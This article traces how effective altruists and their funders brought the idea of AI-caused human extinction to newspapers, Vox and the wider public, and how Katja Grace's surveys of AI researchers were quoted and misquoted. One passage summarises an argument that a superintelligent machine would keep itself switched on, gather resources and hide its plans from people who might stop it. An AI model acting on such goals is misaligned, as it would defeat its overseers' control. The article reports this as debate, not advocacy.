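# Effective altruism in the press: how the view that AI could end humanity reached the general public

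## Who are the effective altruists, and why do some of them fear AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Some effective altruists prioritize preventing human extinction, and many of them think advanced artificial intelligence is its most likely cause. They call AI an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. From about 2014, and especially from 2023, people in or near the movement brought this view from specialist forums to general newspapers, magazines and broadcasts, including left-wing ones.

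The movement's moral starting point is much older than its interest in AI. In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything of moral significance, ought to do so. In the late 2000s, two philosophers at Oxford, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, began turning that duty into a movement. In a conversation with the political writer Yascha Mounk, MacAskill complained that people think hard before investing money but hardly think at all before giving it away. By about 2018 the movement had more than 300 chapters, many of them on college campuses, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

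Effective altruists relied on GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded by two former hedge fund analysts, to decide where to give. It favoured cheap, proven measures, and malaria nets are the standard example. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, from 2022, reports that GiveWell directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 and estimated that this saved more than 36,000 lives. That comes to roughly $5,200 a life.

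### From malaria nets to extinction

The same habit of calculation leads some effective altruists to focus on the risk of human extinction. They compare causes by expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it.

In a made-up example, spending $187 million lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the same money would save if spent on nets. If we also count ten trillion people who might live in later centuries, the expected number rises to ten million, nearly 300 times as many as the nets would save. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was then among the movement's biggest donors, reasoned this way in 2022: "There are trillions of people who have not yet been born." The view that protecting this long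 future is a leading moral priority is called longtermism.

The argument works even without counting trillions of future people. If the danger is near and a grant cuts the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, the expected saving is 800,000 people already alive, which is still more than the same money would save if spent on bed nets. The case therefore depends largely on how big the risk is and whether a grant can reduce it. The method was attractive because its results could be counted, as GiveWell counts nets, but that advantage is lost here because nobody can count extinctions that did not happen. MIT Technology Review also argues that donors to such causes are much harder to hold to account.

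Open Philanthropy, as the movement's largest funder was then called, ranked possible causes by importance, by how little attention others gave them, and by tractability (whether a funder could make progress). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who ran the foundation, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that neither governments nor corporations have an incentive to worry about very unlikely worst cases. Extinction therefore scored well on neglectedness. Climate change did not make the list. Karnofsky called it highly important but thought other problems were more neglected and more tractable.

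Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave a less flattering account of how the priorities shifted. He told MIT Technology Review that a few funders with a particular ideology select, knowingly or not, for ideas that resonate with them. The two accounts are compatible, since people can sincerely believe an argument that does well because rich funders like it.

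The change was visible by 2015, when Dylan Matthews, a reporter at Vox, came back from the movement's global conference and wrote that a cause once mostly about global poverty was turning to computer science research against an AI apocalypse. (Vox later opened a section, Future Perfect, on effective altruist themes.) 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, treats the frugal donor to the global poor as the movement's "old guard" and calls the more ambitious faction dominant. Inside the movement the matter is less settled. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for a meeting of its organisers, reports that some people now see EA as a legacy movement due to fade as AI safety grows, while others want to go back to global health and animal welfare. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental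 work.)

### The rationalists

Much of the worry about AI came to effective altruism from the rationalists, a group that formed around LessWrong, an online forum devoted to spotting cognitive biases and reasoning carefully with probabilities. Rationalists focus on forming accurate beliefs and effective altruists on doing the most good, but the two groups share members, conferences and donors. MIT Technology Review traces EA's interest in AI partly to early work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also started LessWrong.

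### The argument for extinction

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) sets out the case for this fear in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. In his account, evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search and is unlikely to have reached the highest level possible, so people can probably build machines far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon. A highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and nobody yet has a convincing way to make sure its goals match human ones. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to succeed if it stayed switched on, acquired resources and concealed its plans from anyone who might interfere. A machine that outmatched people and did these things would come into conflict with them and could win. Humanity might then die out because people were in the way, even if the machine had no malice towards them.

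Häggström grants that this is not a mathematical proof. He rejects the objection that a really intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong. He says it confuses facts with values, because a machine could understand human morality perfectly and not share it. The step about resources looks easier to challenge. Lee Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, accepts that a machine might seek some power but not that it must seek all of it. "My desire to cross the street does not compel me to conquer the city," he writes. A defender can reply that a person faces police, rivals and fatigue, and a vastly superior machine might not. The strength of that reply depends on how far ahead of everyone else the machine is, which is also in dispute.

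Not every warning about AI and extinction involves a machine that disobeys people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, races between developers or states, accidents in careless organisations, and rogue AI. A newspaper story about "AI doom" may be about a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen.

### How close are the best-known names to the movement?

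The label "effective altruist" became awkward after November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud. Many people who share the movement's ideas, or take its money, now call themselves "EA adjacent" at most. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, is an exception who announced, "I still identify as an effective altruist, not EA adjacent." When people haven't said whether they identify as effective altruists, a grant or a conference talk shows that they have a connection to the movement, but not that they share its beliefs.

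**Katja Grace** co-founded AI Impacts, a research project that tries to answer questions about AI's future with evidence, such as how suddenly past technologies improved. According to her website, *Katja Grace*, she studied human ecology and science communication. Reporters know her chiefly for surveys of AI researchers. In a hiring post, Grace (2022) called AI Impacts "my own best guess at the highest impact place" for her to work, which is how an effective altruist would choose a job. She later gave a talk, *Will AI end everything?* (2023), at one of the movement's conferences. Both connect her to the movement, though neither amounts to calling herself an effective altruist. She has also discussed weak points in the arguments for catastrophe on a podcast, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), and written an essay of counterarguments to the basic case, which another podcast,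 Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, recommends.

**Dan Hendrycks** is a machine learning researcher who earned his doctorate at Berkeley and founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. In May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also advises xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and told Time in 2023 that he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares. His main fear is competition. He expects an international arms race in military AI unless states coordinate, and he estimated an 80% chance that such a race would end in a catastrophe killing all or most of humanity.

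Hendrycks has told the press that he is not an effective altruist. Critics point out that he went through a programme run by 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, and that his centre received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a figure given by Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to him. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies, many with roots in effective altruism, might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines, and it calls utilitarian influence there "a severe insider threat". A discussion among effective altruists, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, names Hendrycks as the essay's author. One participant protested that the movement is, if anything, almost obsessively concerned about human extinction. The essay is good evidence that Hendrycks had distanced himself from the movement by 2026, but it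 does not show that the people it names want humans replaced, and it concedes that perhaps none of them would.

**Eliezer Yudkowsky**, who has no degree, at first wanted to bring about the Singularity, the moment when technology starts to change too fast for people to follow. "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," he wrote in 1998. Two years later he founded the institute that became MIRI for that purpose, as Konstantinou recounts. He then concluded that a superintelligent machine would by default kill everyone, and he has said so ever since, in essays, in a very long Harry Potter fan fiction and, with MIRI's president Nate Soares, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On first meeting a reporter he put the chance at 99.5%, according to *DoomsdAI*, a New York Times profile reprinted by DT Next. A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction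 or a comparable catastrophe is known in slang as their "p(doom)". MIRI moved from technical research to raising the alarm in about 2022, by its own account (MIRI, 2025).

Yudkowsky is primarily a rationalist, close to effective altruism but critical of it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) told effective altruists that their movement and its main funder "had bad AI timelines", meaning poor estimates of when powerful AI would arrive, and had underrated the chance of ruin once it did. He said these mistaken beliefs had controlled the funding. He was asking readers to check his account before he published a fuller critique, so the criticism is provisional, but it is evidence against treating him as the voice of a single movement.

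### Three camps and a funder

All three belong to what this debate calls the AI safety camp, researchers and advocates who worry mainly that advanced AI will escape human control or enable catastrophe. The camp overlaps with effective altruism but is not the same thing.

The AI ethics camp worries mainly about harm AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute and among the camp's best-known members, told MIT Technology Review that she found it very strange to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence. She compared this to preferring a science fiction scenario to "real people, the real world, and current structural issues". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on AI safety, joked in 2022 that he used to think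 AI ethics and AI safety were synonymous and had since learned that the two fields despise each other.

Thorburn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, argue that the two sides disagree mainly about how likely uncontrollable AI is. The safety side thinks it will eventually be possible, while the ethics side sees a negligible chance of that in the foreseeable future. Disputes over urgency, money and good faith follow from this disagreement. They also note that many people fit neither stereotype, that both sides distrust technology companies, and that the political left and right each include believers and sceptics about runaway AI.

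Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and believe that fear of AI does more harm than AI itself. Some call their view "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. The investor Marc Andreessen, probably their most famous ally, has likened slowing AI down to murder. AI Frontiers describes a more extreme wing that sees machines as humanity's rightful heirs and can accept human extinction as a result. It opposes this view and cites one researcher's guess that about 5% of AI professionals hold similar views. But many people who want faster AI development simply expect it to make life better.

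Money for the safety camp comes largely from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its funds come mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. Tuna told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that she identified as an effective altruist. The foundation, which grew out of a joint project with GiveWell, has always funded many other causes, including farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, but its spending on AI risk rose quickly, from about $51 million in total by 2018 to $260 million by 2022. The $51 million included $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, whose board Karnofsky joined. He has since joined Anthropic, an AI company whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. Some of the foundation's money also reaches journalism.

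### Framing and agenda-setting

In media research, framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to emphasize in a news story. When Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sign open letters about extinction, a reporter can present the same event as a warning from people who know the technology or as salesmanship. Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI* (2023) frames the letters as salesmanship, stating that the signatories "stand to benefit by arguing only their products can save us".

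Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which subjects people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those subjects. The Center for AI Safety openly attempted this in its statement of May 2023, which called for extinction risk to become "a global priority" but proposed no policy. The Columbia Journalism Review attributes the statement's brevity to the signatories' disagreement over what the threat looked like and how to stop it, and Hendrycks said that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. A newspaper reader might find extinction far-fetched but still decide, after reading the statement, that governments should spend more time on AI. Pollsters who asked only whether AI might kill everyone would miss this effect, because the statement would have changed the reader's priorities without persuading them that extinction was likely.

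## How did the movement's ideas reach general readers before 2023?

In 2014, nine years before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the fear that AI could end humanity to general readers with his book *Superintelligence*. It became a New York Times best-seller, which surprised people because it is a difficult book. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, calls it "a dense meditation on artificial intelligence".

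Bostrom worries most about an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI learns to improve itself and soon far exceeds the human brain. He compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on people than on gorillas. Khatchadourian credits him less with originality than with applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academia. Bostrom had come across some of those ideas in 1996, before effective altruism existed, in an online discussion group of transhumanists, people who hope technology will free humans from disease, ageing and even death.

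Famous readers brought Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* a much wider audience than its arguments alone could have. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, a news story about the tweet, reported that users had shared and liked it thousands of times. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates praised the book during a talk in China and said he could not understand people who saw no problem. The World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates* (2016) reported that by June 2016 it was one of two books on AI he thought everyone should read. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute used both men's words to advertise the book.

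Musk and Gates were not AI researchers, and many prominent researchers disagreed with them. Khatchadourian observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another researcher said he worried about the danger no more than he worried about overpopulation on Mars. They were confident partly because the AI of 2015 could barely guide a robot to open a door, a reason that no longer holds. Khatchadourian also noted that the argument was happening on blogs and in the popular press, outside peer-reviewed journals, and that both sides appeared there in caricature.

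### Vox hires some effective altruists

A tweet from Musk led to a weekend of newspaper coverage, but regular coverage needed reporters assigned to the movement's ideas. Vox, an American site known for explaining the news, hired some in 2018. On 15 October it launched Future Perfect, a section with its own newsletter and podcast.

Vox launched a section on effective altruism in 2018. A year later, in *Future Perfect*, a talk to effective altruists, Kelsey Piper traced the idea for the section to an old argument between Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein, who had both covered Senate procedure at the Washington Post. Matthews would ask whether any of it was really important, and Klein, who later co-founded Vox, would answer that if they covered what was really important, they would write only about malaria. Matthews made the argument more formally in Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective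 altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), saying that traditional sections gave too little coverage to some subjects with large effects on people and that effective altruism was a good lens for finding them. His example was animal welfare. Nieman Lab's report does not mention AI.

Matthews led the section with Elbert Ventura, an editor, and wrote for it alongside Piper and Abby Higgins. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 over 14 months, which paid for new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and let Matthews give up the politics beat. 80,000 Hours' interview with Piper, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, describes the funder as giving "very little editorial direction".

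The movement's ideas came to Future Perfect through its staff rather than through Rockefeller, which was not an effective altruist foundation. Piper told her audience that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists. She also said that the section was not a project of the movement, and that it would report in detail if GiveWell turned out to be "fraudulently buying yachts".

Rockefeller did not renew its grant, which Piper attributed to the section being a stretch from the foundation's usual work. The EA Forum, the movement's message board, lists the later major donors as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. Piper had said that Future Perfect would probably refuse money directly from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, because readers, "and possibly us", might stop feeling that the writers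 could say whatever they thought. It still took money from some donors with similar ideas, such as Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities much as GiveWell rates health charities.

### What the section published on AI

AI was one of several subjects, along with global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and the reliability of science. Piper wrote about AI within three weeks of the launch. In *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*, Piper (2018) told readers that concern about the risk was not just a quirk of Musk's.

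Piper's long explainer for Vox followed in December. *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (Piper, 2018) covered the subject in nine questions, including how a system trained on large amounts of data might find solutions its designers did not expect, and how an AI might design a better AI. Like earlier coverage, it used famous names to catch the reader's attention, opening with warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. But it soon turned to researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, and based its case on their view that careless use of advanced AI "could end all life on earth". It also reported the doubts of sceptics, some of whom thought such systems were too distant to worry about.

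Effective altruists then used the article. The EA Handbook (2020), a set of introductory readings, included it in the chapter on AI. Open Philanthropy also lists it on *In the News*, a page of selected coverage of the foundation's work and its grantees. This shows that the movement thought the article a good account of its views, but not that anyone in the movement asked for it to be written.

Piper had doubts about whether publicity about AI would help. She described a simple story, in which technology companies are about to do something stupid and governments should regulate them first. In a more complicated story, anyone who builds advanced AI, including a government or a nonprofit, will face hard technical problems that even strict rules might not solve. If coverage taught the public the simple story and the complicated one turned out to be true, she said, the coverage could use up public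 approval and get in the way. Reporters often invite corrections from people who know a subject. Piper invited them from effective altruists, who also had a cause to promote, and asked them to email her when an article seemed to do more harm than good.

### Who read it?

Most of what is known about the early audience comes from Piper. She estimated that about 10,000 people read almost everything the section published. The popular articles reached millions, and one about the backlash against plant-based meat had 2.5 million viewers in a few days. Articles on global health and development rarely reached many people beyond the regular readers. She said AI "does pretty well" but gave no figure.

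Many departments at Vox had targets for page views, but Future Perfect depended much less on page views. When the moderator asked what would have happened without grants, Piper said Vox had planned to keep the writers but would probably have moved them towards subjects that drew readers, such as AI and plant-based meat. By her account, philanthropy mainly protected the articles on poverty, and AI would have taken up more of the section if advertising alone had funded it.

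The articles' readers included Barack Obama, who recommended a few of them, and senators, who shared pieces about their own policies. Piper thought Vox's reputation as a liberal outlet limited its reach, and she wanted similar sections at publications with other politics.

The clearest evidence that readers acted on what they read comes from charitable donations. People who gave through GiveWell's website and explained why attributed about $250,000 of donations in 2018 to Vox. Vox's Future Perfect section existed for only the last eleven weeks of that year, although those weeks include the season when most people give. There is no comparable record of readers who became worried about AI.

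The press did not bring most members into the movement. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew and 13.5% from 80,000 Hours. Books, articles and blog posts together accounted for 13.1%, and Vox could have supplied only part of that. The survey leaves out people who read that AI could end humanity and believed it, but never got involved with an effective altruist group. Those readers may matter more to the spread of the idea.

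### A good summer for longtermism

By August 2022, Future Perfect had nine staff and the movement had become rich. In a Vox essay that month, Matthews put the resources behind the movement at roughly $26.6 billion and called AI a dominant focus of the past decade.

The same month, William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, his case for longtermism. He summarised it for the BBC and at greater length for the New York Times, and the New Yorker profiled him. Axios' *Effective altruism* said that "nearly all of the coverage has been positive", even though longtermism was highly controversial among people in philanthropy. This was one reporter's impression around publication day rather than a count. MacAskill himself wrote two of the three pieces Axios mentions, so their favourable tone is not surprising.

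Some of the press had turned critical of the movement before FTX collapsed. Axios was less enthusiastic about the movement than the coverage it described. It said the big funders' grants could look quixotic, and quoted the New Yorker's joke that a group of moral philosophers and computer scientists had concluded that the people most likely to save the future were moral philosophers and computer scientists. In October, MIT Technology Review called the movement a conservative project that leaves decisions to a small set of technocrats. Its article opened with Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Bostrom's institute. He had run for Congress in Oregon with $11 million of support from a political committee backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, and one voter called him "Mr. Creepy Funds".

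### After FTX

Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for work on AI safety, among other things. When his exchange failed in November 2022, the fund's leaders resigned and warned that they would probably be unable to honour many of their grants (Fortune, 2022).

Bankman-Fried also funded news organisations, which are listed in Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*. His family foundation had promised millions to ProPublica and The Intercept for reporting on pandemics and biosafety, and had given about $630,000 to a project that supports reporting on criminal justice. He had personally invested in Semafor, a news start-up. Future Perfect had a $200,000 grant for a project planned for 2023, on what Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* describes as bottlenecks in technology and innovation. As the recipients described them, none of the grants was for reporting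 on AI.

Vox had disclosed its grant before the collapse, in Matthews's August essay. Matthews disclosed it again in December in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), adding that the terms gave Future Perfect editorial independence and ownership of its work. Vox's *Can effective altruism be redeemed?* (2023), a podcast interview with Holden Karnofsky, also carried a disclosure note. The Intercept, by contrast, published an article that mentioned Bankman-Fried's political spending without disclosing its grant from him. A spokesperson later called the omission a mistake.

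Vox took longer to decide what to do with the money. Matthews wrote that returning it was complicated because it might not reach the victims. A spokesperson then told Defector that Future Perfect had spent $14,000, had put the project on hold, and would give the remaining $186,000 to a restitution fund "if and when" one existed. A day after Defector published that answer, ProPublica (2022) announced it would return the $1.6 million it had received and end its relationship with the foundation.

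Future Perfect also produced one of the most damaging stories about Bankman-Fried, its former donor. Piper interviewed him by direct message that November, and he was dismissive about ethics. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, in the New Yorker, reported that critics immediately took his comments as proof that the movement was a sham. MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried had betrayed its principles. The New Republic objected that this reply avoided more basic questions about ethics under capitalism. In his December essay, Matthews argued that the movement needed much stronger guardrails but was still worth keeping. Defector called this "an arrogant defense", but rejected the accusation that Bankman-Fried had bought favourable coverage. It complained that newsrooms had to depend on rich patrons at all.

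These articles were about money, character and whether good ends excuse bad means. The fraud gave reporters a reason to distrust some of the people who warned about AI, but it did not affect whether the warning was right.

Most Americans seem to have missed the affair, at least as a story about effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* surveyed 6,130 people in April 2022, and 19% claimed to have heard of it. The researchers then checked whether respondents knew what it was. Their strictest estimate was 2.6%, which they suspected was still too high. In a follow-up survey after the collapse, which appeared on The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of posts from the movement's forum, about 16% claimed to have heard of it. The margins of error are wide enough that awareness may not have fallen, but there is no sign that it jumped. Most people who came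 across the extinction argument in the news probably did not connect it with a movement they had never heard of.

### Where the writers went

Klein was the first of the section's founders to leave. By early 2021 he had a column and a podcast at the New York Times, and 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as a regular listener.

In August 2025, Piper moved to The Argument, a new liberal magazine, where she covers AI, technology, science and politics. Its investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. The Nation (2025) described the magazine's circle as "billionaires and the rationalist thinkers who love them" and Piper's Vox columns as "tech-boosting". The second label is odd, since she had written an article on AI as a threat to humanity.

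Two of Piper's senior colleagues went to work for the foundation itself. Matthews joined in December 2025, just after it became Coefficient Giving. His staff page, *Dylan Matthews*, lists his work as grants for economic growth and related subjects, not AI. *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* (Roush, 2026) reports that Bryan Walsh, Vox's senior editorial director, followed in August 2026 as a senior editor and writer. In 2019, Piper had thought that a direct grant from the same foundation would compromise the section. The moves show how close the two workplaces had become, but they are not evidence that either man wrote with a future employer in mind.

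Future Perfect turned back towards its first subject, global health. Vox's *The 2025 Future Perfect 25* (2025), the section's annual list of influential people, concentrated on global health because of cuts to foreign aid, although the introduction still counted the existential risks of AI among the section's concerns. The following month Vox announced another section with a philanthropic sponsor, on growth. According to Radio Free's *How Vox's new Silicon Valley-funded 'Abundance' vertical* (2025), the foundation of John Arnold, a former energy trader who had also invested in The Argument, pays for all of it. The article argues that the new section's subject suits the technology industry's political priorities.

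In May 2026 James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems agreed to buy Vox, along with New York magazine and a podcast network, for more than $300 million, according to people who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When it completed the purchase, Lupa said that Vox had tens of thousands of paying subscribers across the whole site.

In the July version of its ethics policy, Vox (2026) promises disclosure when it writes about a company with which it has "a current grant funding or investment relationship". That wording does not cover past donors, or a foundation that has hired the site's former editors. A separate clause on conflicts of interest could cover them, but it requires disclosure only "when editorially appropriate".

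## How did Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers end up in so many news stories?

In 2016, a year after Khatchadourian noticed that people who dismissed the danger tended to work in AI, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several collaborators began asking AI researchers for numerical estimates. Grace has now led the survey four times. It gave reporters AI researchers' own figure for the risk of extinction, which they could not get from Bostrom's arguments or Musk's tweets.

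Bostrom had tried a similar survey while preparing *Superintelligence*. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter they sent to the 100 most cited people in the field, in which they warned that the results would "only reflect the actual views of researchers if we get nearly everybody" to answer. Grace's surveys have had much lower response rates than that.

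The 2016 round went to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and about a fifth replied. For the next round, the team wrote to about 4,271 authors from the same conferences and received 738 answers, some of them partial, a response rate of 17% (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In October 2023, the team expanded the survey to six conferences and journals. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, offered $50 for taking part, and heard from 2,778 people, or 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). A fourth round followed in 2024, and a year later Grace was still describing its results as "coming soon".

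### The questions about extinction

Survey respondents must assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Since 2022 the survey has also included direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents, chosen at random, estimate the probability that future AI advances will lead to this. Others estimate the probability that it will happen because people cannot control advanced AI. In 2023 a third group estimated the probability that AI would cause it within 100 years.

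| What respondents gave a probability for | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines that do every task better | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| The same | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| The same | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
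| The same | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In 2023 several well-known writers repeated the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The claim came from a 2022 survey for which AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people. Of these, 738 replied, and 162 answered the question about control. Their median answer was 10%, so at least half of them, or 81 people, gave 10% or more. Those 81 people, about 2% of everyone contacted, are the "half of AI researchers" in the claim.

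Other questions from the same summer would support different headlines. The 149 people whose question did not mention control gave a median of 5%, so a reporter could say only that half of researchers saw at least a 5% chance. On the question about an "extremely bad" outcome, 48% of 559 people gave at least a 10% chance, but they were assuming that machines better than people at everything will exist. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

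A sample of 162 is small, but if those people were typical of researchers in general, the true share would probably be within about eight percentage points of half. In 2023, 661 people answered the question about control, and 51.4% of them put the probability at 10% or more.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, but respondents gave it a higher probability. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise or come from a known habit of judging a specific story more likely than a general one. The gap reappeared a year later in much larger samples, which makes noise a poor explanation. The survey's most quotable number therefore seems to be five points higher because of the phrasing.

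None of the questions is about extinction alone, either. Grace lists this among the survey's real weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her October 2025 reply to critics. She included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's story. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. She accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary.

### How the number reached newspapers

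The 2016 survey was already a success with the press, but not because of extinction. On the *Media* page of her website, Grace cites a count of 137 news stories about the survey and a ranking as the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. The headlines of the 27 items on her shortened list of that coverage are about jobs and dates, such as Yahoo's "AI may beat humans at everything in 45 years", and none mentions extinction.

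Of the nine articles Grace lists about the 2023 survey, six mention extinction or the end of humanity in the headline. Yet researchers' median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But the news around the surveys had changed, because ChatGPT had come out and hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction.

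The extinction figures became prominent in spring 2023. On 12 March Ezra Klein used the survey in a New York Times column, *This Changes Everything* (Klein, 2023). He quoted the question about control in full and gave the median reply as 10%. He did not say that 162 people had answered it, or that the median reply to a more general question was 5%. In his next paragraph he replaced "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" with "wiping out humanity", and asked readers whether they would work on a technology with a one-in-ten chance of doing that.

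Klein also quoted Grace's sarcastic summary of why people in AI thought slowing down was impossible. They were "arrogant enough" to think they might build a "god-machine", but not so "delusional" as to think they could get many people to coordinate.

Other stories followed within weeks. AI Impacts kept a list of notable citations of the 2022 survey, and five of the first ten are from the New York Times. These include Klein's column, his interview with his former Vox colleague Kelsey Piper, and an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors. The Economist, Bloomberg, Politico and Vox are also on the list, and Grace's website adds NBC's evening news and a discussion paper from the British government. By Piper's account, she and Klein were both effective altruists. The movement's networks may have helped the survey reach the Times, though there is no evidence that they did, and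 a columnist writing about AI in 2023 could easily have found it without them. The connection is clearer for the Japanese news agency Kyodo, which drew on a talk Grace gave at an effective altruism conference, according to a newsletter from AI Impacts (2023).

Sundin soon disputed the claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, accusing Harari, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the physicist Max Tegmark of spreading something untrue, and pointing readers to a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

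Grace described the result more carefully in TIME at the end of May. She wrote that she had surveyed more than 550 researchers, counting only those who answered the question, not the larger number who replied to the survey. Nearly half of them, she said, thought high-level machine intelligence, "if built", would carry at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The next round of results came out in January 2024, and most headlines used the 5% median. New Scientist had "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct", while Business Insider wrote that there was "only a 5% chance". Both presented the midpoint of a very wide range of guesses as if it were a collective finding. Piper's headline in Vox, which said thousands of experts were "torn", was closer to the data. AI Impacts had summarised the result as a median of 5% or more for "human extinction or similar", but the press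 tended to leave out "or similar".

Reporters got some of the survey's numbers wrong. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, when the mean for that question was 16.2%. Gizmodo wrote that about half of the optimists in the survey gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when about half had given an outcome that bad at least a 5% chance.

People who use the survey can still choose among its figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, cites a mean of 14.4% for extinction within a century, nearly three times the median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to build superintelligence. A higher number would have strengthened its case, but it uses the lowest of the available shares, 38%, and states the assumption behind it.

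By September 2026 the "10%" in the headlines had a different source. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. This was one man's estimate, and it was more alarming than the survey's because it covered only ten years and counted only extinction, not disempowerment. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed the estimate to "researchers" and shortened the period to "this decade". To show that Hubinger was not alone, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed estimates from famous people, including 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Musk.

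### "AI Is Not an Arms Race"

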